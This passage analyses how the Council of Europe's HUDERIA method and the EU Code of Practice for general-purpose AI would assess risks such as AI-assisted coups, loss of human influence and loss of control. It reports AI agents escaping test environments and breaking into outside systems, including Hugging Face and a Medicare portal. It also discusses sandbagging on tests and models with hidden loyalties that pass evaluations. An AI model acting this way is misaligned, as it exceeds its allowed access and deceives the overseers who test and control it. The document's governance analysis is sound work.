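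Article 5 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is stronger, at least in its wording. Its first paragraph requires parties to have measures that seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions". It expressly includes the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The word "effectiveness" is important because a parliament can keep its members and its legal independence but lose the ability to make a government do anything.

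An AI-assisted coup clearly falls under this paragraph. Gradual loss of influence fits less well, because a ministry that automates its paperwork is not using AI to undermine institutions. The second paragraph applies wherever people develop or use AI, even if they do not use it for that purpose. It requires measures that seek to protect democratic processes, including fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. A government could interpret "democratic processes" broadly enough to cover its own dependence on citizens, but the text does not require this.

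The treaty barely addresses the economic side of the argument about gradual loss of influence. The preamble encourages parties to consider wider effects on employment and labour, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. If people lose political influence because the state no longer needs their taxes, the cause lies mostly outside what the treaty expressly regulates.

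The exclusions for national security and defence are a bigger problem in the coup scenario, because soldiers and intelligence officers are the people whose refusal to take part matters most. The treaty doesn't require a government to assess the military and security systems that would make a coup easier. A defence ministry could still use HUDERIA voluntarily.

### Where the method fits badly

The examples in the COBRA Resources mostly concern wrong or unfair treatment of people. An AI system could also weaken the separation of powers and oversight of the executive by working as intended, because AI agents that follow orders efficiently are more useful for a coup than unreliable ones. Area 17 mentions both safeguards but has no example of this kind.

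Two questions about replacing an existing system show the problem. Under B.3.1, the team considers whether anyone has found and fixed the flaws of the old system, which may consist of people. The question doesn't prompt the team to list the old system's strengths, such as a tax inspector's ability to refuse an illegal order. B.3.2 covers the replacement of systems that serve a high-impact function, but the dangers it mentions are outages and disruption during the change, so a smooth replacement would pass.

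HUDERIA's definition of reversibility leaves a larger gap, because it covers affected persons but not institutions. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the court recovered much faster than the families, but after a seizure of power, institutions could take longer to recover than individuals. Within months, a new regime could compensate the officials it had dismissed, but the country might not regain an independent judiciary for a generation.

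A team can fill this gap by rating reversibility for the institution separately. It needs to ask who could reverse the change, whether they would still have the legal power and practical means to do so, and how long it would take. A parliament with the legal power to cancel a contract may still lack the practical means to reverse the change if the agents also run payroll, tax collection and the parliament's own research service, and nobody else knows how to do these jobs.

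There is also a conflict of interest, because the organisation that wants the system usually assesses it. One of the "zero questions" is how well the system will meet that organisation's needs. This is normally sensible, but if the head of government wants officials who never refuse an order, it is a warning sign if the system meets that need perfectly. An assessor who reports to the head of government is also badly placed to say so. Someone outside the government, such as a parliamentary committee or a national audit office, should therefore assess any system that could strengthen the government against other institutions.

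### AI agents in the civil service

A hypothetical country of 10 million people has 100,000 civil servants. Its government plans to replace 60,000 of them over four years with AI agents from a single company. The agents will assess taxes, pay benefits, issue permits, draft regulations and prepare ministers' answers to parliament. This may well lower costs and shorten waits, as the government expects.

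HUDERIA would help the assessor with ordinary problems, such as biased decisions, leaked data and lost jobs. The questions on reach in list A would also lead the assessor to consider democracy and the rule of law, because the agents will affect the whole population for a long time. The answer to question C.7.1, on how far a system takes or informs decisions, would show that the agents do much more than give advice.

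List F would be less reliable. Of its seven public administration domains, only migration and border control lists the rule of law, and none lists democracy. The assessor would do better to look under "institutions and political processes", which lists both.

The assessor then needs to rate two possible impacts. One is that ministers, or someone at the supplier, use the agents to carry out unlawful orders. The other is that the government no longer depends on its staff, even if everyone obeys the law. The assessor could record the following.

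| Variable | Unlawful orders | Loss of dependence on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Very serious: the agents could disable several checks on the government at once | Slight at first, and more serious as the agents take over more work |
| Scope | 10 million people, plus parliament, the courts and the electoral authority; no clear end date | The same people and institutions, plus future voters, over decades |
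| Reversibility for persons | Mixed: the state can repay money, but not years in prison | Fairly good: dismissed staff can find other work or receive compensation |
| Reversibility for institutions | Poor if the bodies that would reverse the change rely on the same agents | Good in the first year; poor after the fourth, when experienced staff have left |
| Probability | Unknown | High that dependence falls; unknown how much influence citizens lose as a result |

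For scale, the assessor can estimate how many people it takes to carry out an unlawful order. Suppose a minister wants to cut off opposition supporters' benefits. Under the old system, 200 officials have to take part, and each has a 2% chance of refusing publicly or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. After the change, five people supervise the agents, so the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

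These numbers are invented, and real officials do not decide independently. They watch their colleagues, and most may stay silent if the first few obey. One refusal may not stop the order either, and a well-designed agent might refuse it. But an assessor can count the people whose cooperation an order needs before anyone signs a contract. Requiring more approvals could be a remedy. If 50 officials in several independent bodies had to approve such a measure, the chance of a refusal or leak would be about 64% on the same assumptions.

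Probability is harder to rate. The past frequency of coups in established democracies is a poor guide because those plotters needed many helpers. The assessor should leave the rating as "unknown" and record the conditions that would make an unlawful order easier to carry out, including a single supplier, secret changes to the agents' instructions and the absence of anyone who could switch the agents off without the government's consent.

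Several measures would reduce both risks. The government could buy from more than one independent supplier, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for critical systems. It could require parliament's consent for changes to the agents' basic instructions and give the audit office full records of what the agents do. It could also keep enough trained staff to run essential services without the agents, and test this once a year. These measures would use up some of the money the agents were supposed to save, so the assessor should include their cost when weighing the project's benefits.

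The Council of Europe recommends introducing AI systems gradually to find problems early. That would work well for errors in benefit payments. But if a project gradually makes the state less dependent on people, a team that compares each stage only with the previous one could approve every step, because each change would seem small. The team should also compare every stage with the civil service as it was before the project began.

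### What no single assessment could show

Suppose the country has twelve ministries and each buys its own AI agents. Each ministry's assessor could accurately write that the purchase does not change much because the rest of the state still depends on people. Four years later, all twelve statements could be false. HUDERIA's questions about systems operating together might prompt an assessor to mention the other ministries, but would not give the assessor access to their plans.

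The police and the army are even harder to include in the assessment. Whether the government could enforce an unlawful order depends heavily on how much of their work the police and the army have automated, which may be secret. The same supplier might serve them under a different contract. An assessor who examined only the tax agents could then miss the danger that one company, or one person inside it, had influence over both tax collection and the use of force.

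The assessment could miss a model's secret loyalty altogether. The assessor can check who trained the model, who can change it and what tests it passed. But a model with a well-hidden loyalty would pass the tests, so passing them would be weaker evidence than it looks.

Much of the gradual scenario also happens outside government. How the agents affect citizens' influence depends on whether people still earn wages, pay taxes and produce the culture they consume. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the response would therefore have to happen downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure that people's social and economic needs are met.

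Someone would need to monitor the whole country. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of widely consumed content created by humans. Smuha suggests a public agency to track AI's effects on society, and notes that existing indexes divide the rule of law into measurable parts. Across the civil service, the agency could count how many public functions could continue without human staff and how many suppliers they depend on, and calculate what share of revenue comes from people's work.

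Individual assessors could use these totals in their own ratings. The tax ministry's assessor, for example, would know that the police were buying AI agents from the same company. But assessors could not tell from the totals how little a government can depend on its people before it stops serving them, because no country has reached that point with AI. Parliament would have to set a limit before the evidence was complete, and could do so most easily while the government still needed the staff it planned to replace.

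## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: assessment that starts from capabilities

A team using HUDERIA starts with a system's purpose and the people it may affect, while a company following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI starts with what its model can do. Starting with capabilities addresses two weaknesses of HUDERIA in the earlier cases. A team could overlook a model's ability to break into networks, and it could leave a pandemic out of its assessment because one was unlikely.

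The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code and published the final text in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments and applies only to the most capable models. Companies can sign the Code to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, though signing is not conclusive evidence that they do.

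### What counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act's term "systemic risk" is narrower than it sounds. A risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
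- The impact can spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

The first condition excludes many risks. However serious a risk is, it is not systemic in this sense if an old model could do the same harm equally well.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). Performing that many would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ a second. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

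Computing power is easy to measure before a model has been tested, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or take capabilities into account.

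### From identification to a decision

A company that signs the Code must carry out a full assessment at least before it releases a model, with lighter tests during development. It begins by identifying risks, and four of them are compulsory:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
2. **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
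3. **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
4. **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes concentration of power and risks to privacy, non-discrimination, economic security and democratic processes. It then considers 37 possible sources of risk, such as the ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to act without regard for the law, and access to tools. For every risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

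Next, the company analyses the risks by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out the routes to harm, estimating the harm's probability and severity, and planning how to monitor the model after release. The testers have to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could. This can mean giving the model better tools, more computing power and few or no safeguards. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Some tests must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. For most risks, Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days an appropriate time for testing.

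The Code leaves the form of the estimate open. It can be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or entirely qualitative. The Code is about as permissive here as the HUDERIA Methodology, which also prescribes no score.

The big difference is what the company does with the result. In advance, it has to define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For cyber offence, a company could choose these (invented) tiers:

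| Tier | What the model can do | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a skilled attacker with parts of an attack | Ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | Take over a weakly defended network without help | Close monitoring of customers |
| 3 | Take over a hardened network without help | Access only for approved security firms |

The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or someone gets around the safeguards. For example, it might place a model in tier 3 if the model succeeds in one run out of ten, rather than wait until it succeeds in half.

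The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. A team using HUDERIA can also decide against a system, but it does so by weighing benefits against risks, a step the Code's rule does not explicitly include.

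Companies decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. They can later loosen their limits by revising their safety framework, the document that contains the tiers, if they record the reasons and give the new version to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, within five working days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the advance criteria as critical, but it is a little too optimistic in saying that they prevent a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release.

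### Checks on the company

The company sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the company must justify its decision to proceed, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. It normally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months. HUDERIA users set their own review dates and have no regulator to report to.

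Independent outside testers must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already qualified as a safe reference, or unless the company has searched properly and found no qualified tester. The second exception could matter because few organisations can test for biological or advanced cyber risks.

Samwald and colleagues also try to separate the people who assess risks from those who want to release the model. A company can partly satisfy the rules on responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and adds a checklist.

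Under the Code, a company must send an initial report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the agency concerned after documenting its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. The Code's deadlines would not necessarily have helped, because they cover reports to regulators, not to victims, and it is doubtful that they apply to an unreleased agent's actions in Australia.

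### Signatories and enforcement by late 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and has to show its compliance in some other way.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission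 spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Two incidents that summer led to the first test of enforcement. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission sought more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By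 early December it had not announced a fine or a recall.

The companies may have a good legal defence. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes real-world once an agent enters another company's systems, but lawmakers evidently had planned trials in mind. The Code does cover development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot give the Commission powers that the Act withholds.

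### HUDERIA and the Code side by side

| | HUDERIA | Code of Practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None fixed; a user can assess any AI system | A general-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Unit assessed | A system in its context, with ratings for each impact, area of concern and affected group | A model, including versions with few safeguards |
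| Who assesses | A public authority or project team | The model's developer, with some separation between risk and product staff |
| How risks are ranked | By scale, scope, reversibility and probability; the user chooses how to combine them | By probability and severity, then against tiers set in advance |
| When to stop | When the risks outweigh the benefits, or the system is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | When any systemic risk is unacceptable under the developer's own criteria |
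| Outside review | Optional | Required, with exceptions; the AI Office also receives a report |
| Legal force | None | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding and the Commission can impose fines |
| Democracy and the rule of law | Two of the 17 areas of concern | Both are in the Code's objectives; democratic processes are an example to consider, and harmful manipulation is compulsory |

The difference in ranking matters most for catastrophic hazards. A team using HUDERIA ranks risks against each other and may put late benefit payments ahead of a pandemic. The Code requires each risk to be acceptable on its own, so ordinary problems, however many there are, cannot lower the priority of a pandemic.

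### Which method catches which hazard

The Code would not cover the Dutch childcare benefits model, because the model did only one job. A HUDERIA assessment would have identified the discrimination and, if the team was careful, the failure of the courts. The AI Act deals with cases like this separately in Article 27, which requires certain users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments. Article 27 focuses on harm to people and groups, so it has no real equivalent of HUDERIA's area on the rule of law.

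In the Romanian example, the Code would not cover the recommender, which is not a general-purpose model, but the EU's separate law on online platforms does. The language model's developer would have to assess harmful manipulation, whereas under HUDERIA it could easily have overlooked democracy altogether. The developer might still find the risk acceptable, since the experiment with GPT-3's propaganda suggests that a covert campaign would hardly need a frontier model to write its comments. The Code is better suited to long persuasive conversations, which newer models may be much better at.

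For criminal hacking, the Code is clearly stronger than HUDERIA. A developer has to test for it even if customers buy the model to book hotels, so identifying the hazard doesn't depend on someone having thought of it. Break-ins that nobody requested fall under loss of control. The Code's open-ended tests and list of tendencies would help with these, but the dispute over research leaves a gap inside laboratories, where the Medicare breach occurred.

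The Code also works better for the engineered pandemic. A developer cannot drop the hazard early because it seems improbable, and a lack of data leads to a wider safety margin rather than a lower rating. Testing is compulsory, so a developer gains no advantage by leaving a model untested. The remaining weakness is that developers set their own tiers, so two companies could test the same model, get the same result and reach opposite decisions.

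An AI-assisted seizure of power is harder for both the Code and HUDERIA to address. The Code includes "concentration of power" among its examples and requires companies to protect models against insiders, including senior managers. This could help against someone who secretly trains a model to be loyal to them. It does little about a president who openly buys obedient agents, because the Code covers the company that develops the model rather than the government that uses it. HUDERIA would be more useful in that case if the government used it and allowed an independent assessment.

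Neither method is likely to catch the gradual loss of human influence, because each developer could accurately report that its own model changes little. The Code has a better concept of reversibility, though. Samwald and colleagues describe a risk as hard to reverse if it creates "persistent changes" that take extraordinary effort to remedy. This description can apply to a parliament or an economy as well as a person, whereas HUDERIA's definition covers only restoring affected persons.

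### The dispute over rights and democracy

Critics objected that the experts drafting the Code were giving too little weight to rights and democracy. Earlier drafts had treated large-scale discrimination as one of the main risks. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it, along with other risks to rights and society, to a list of additional risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act.

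The critics based their case largely on the Act, whose definition of systemic risk explicitly covers fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Act's preamble also mentions harmful bias and threats to democratic values in the same passage as weapons and cyberattacks. The critics feared, too, that companies would ignore any risk they were not required to assess, particularly when their testers were already busy with the required ones.

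The drafters' statement contains the main argument against this criticism, though it does not discuss the criticism directly. The drafters considered the core of the legal definition to be that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Ordinary software can also discriminate, and other laws already deal with that. On this reading, a code for 5 to 15 companies should focus on what only their models make possible. The drafters also mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

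The final text is a compromise. It now requires companies to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, and they "will draw upon" the list of examples, which includes discrimination and risks to democratic processes. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, describes the four specified risks as needing particular attention. This is accurate, because the requirements for other risks are still weaker. The developer decides whether those risks are systemic and may judge them by something other than measurable tiers.

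The drafters have the better argument on discrimination, which rarely requires a frontier model. The critics have a stronger point on democracy, because damage to an election can depend at least as much on how many people a model reaches as on how capable it is, and the Act's definition mentions reach. The critics have since gained some influence over how the Act works in practice. In November 2026 a deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe became co-chair of the Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

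### Joining the two

Several organisations follow both processes. The Council of Europe admitted The Future Society, Pour Demain and ALLAI as observers to the CDNET, the committee now responsible for HUDERIA. In an open letter to EU leaders on frontier models, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, called for full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code, including fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare. The Code's drafters had a similar concern in 2025, when they recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

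These demands concern EU law and a new international board for AI, not HUDERIA. No published proposal appears to combine HUDERIA with the Code. The closest official plan is the CDNET's report on interoperability. The Council of Europe also lists compatibility with other frameworks among HUDERIA's aims. It names the EU's fundamental rights assessment, but not the Code. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) covers combining rights assessment with ethics assessment instead.

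HUDERIA and the Code would fit together fairly easily. When a developer looks for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, it could work through HUDERIA's 17 areas of concern, including the rule of law, which the Code's list of examples omits. It could also use HUDERIA's consultation process, since the Code already suggests interviews and community consultations as sources of information. The developer could then pass its test results to the organisations that use the model. In the invented country that replaces civil servants with AI agents, the national audit office could learn from the developer what the agents can do, and use HUDERIA to assess how they would affect parliament and the courts.

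The main obstacle is confidentiality. The full report on a model goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary that omits commercially sensitive details and anything that could weaken the safeguards. The audit office would need more than this summary, such as the agents' basic instructions and the results of tests run without safeguards. It could insist that the contract require them, but only before the government signs.
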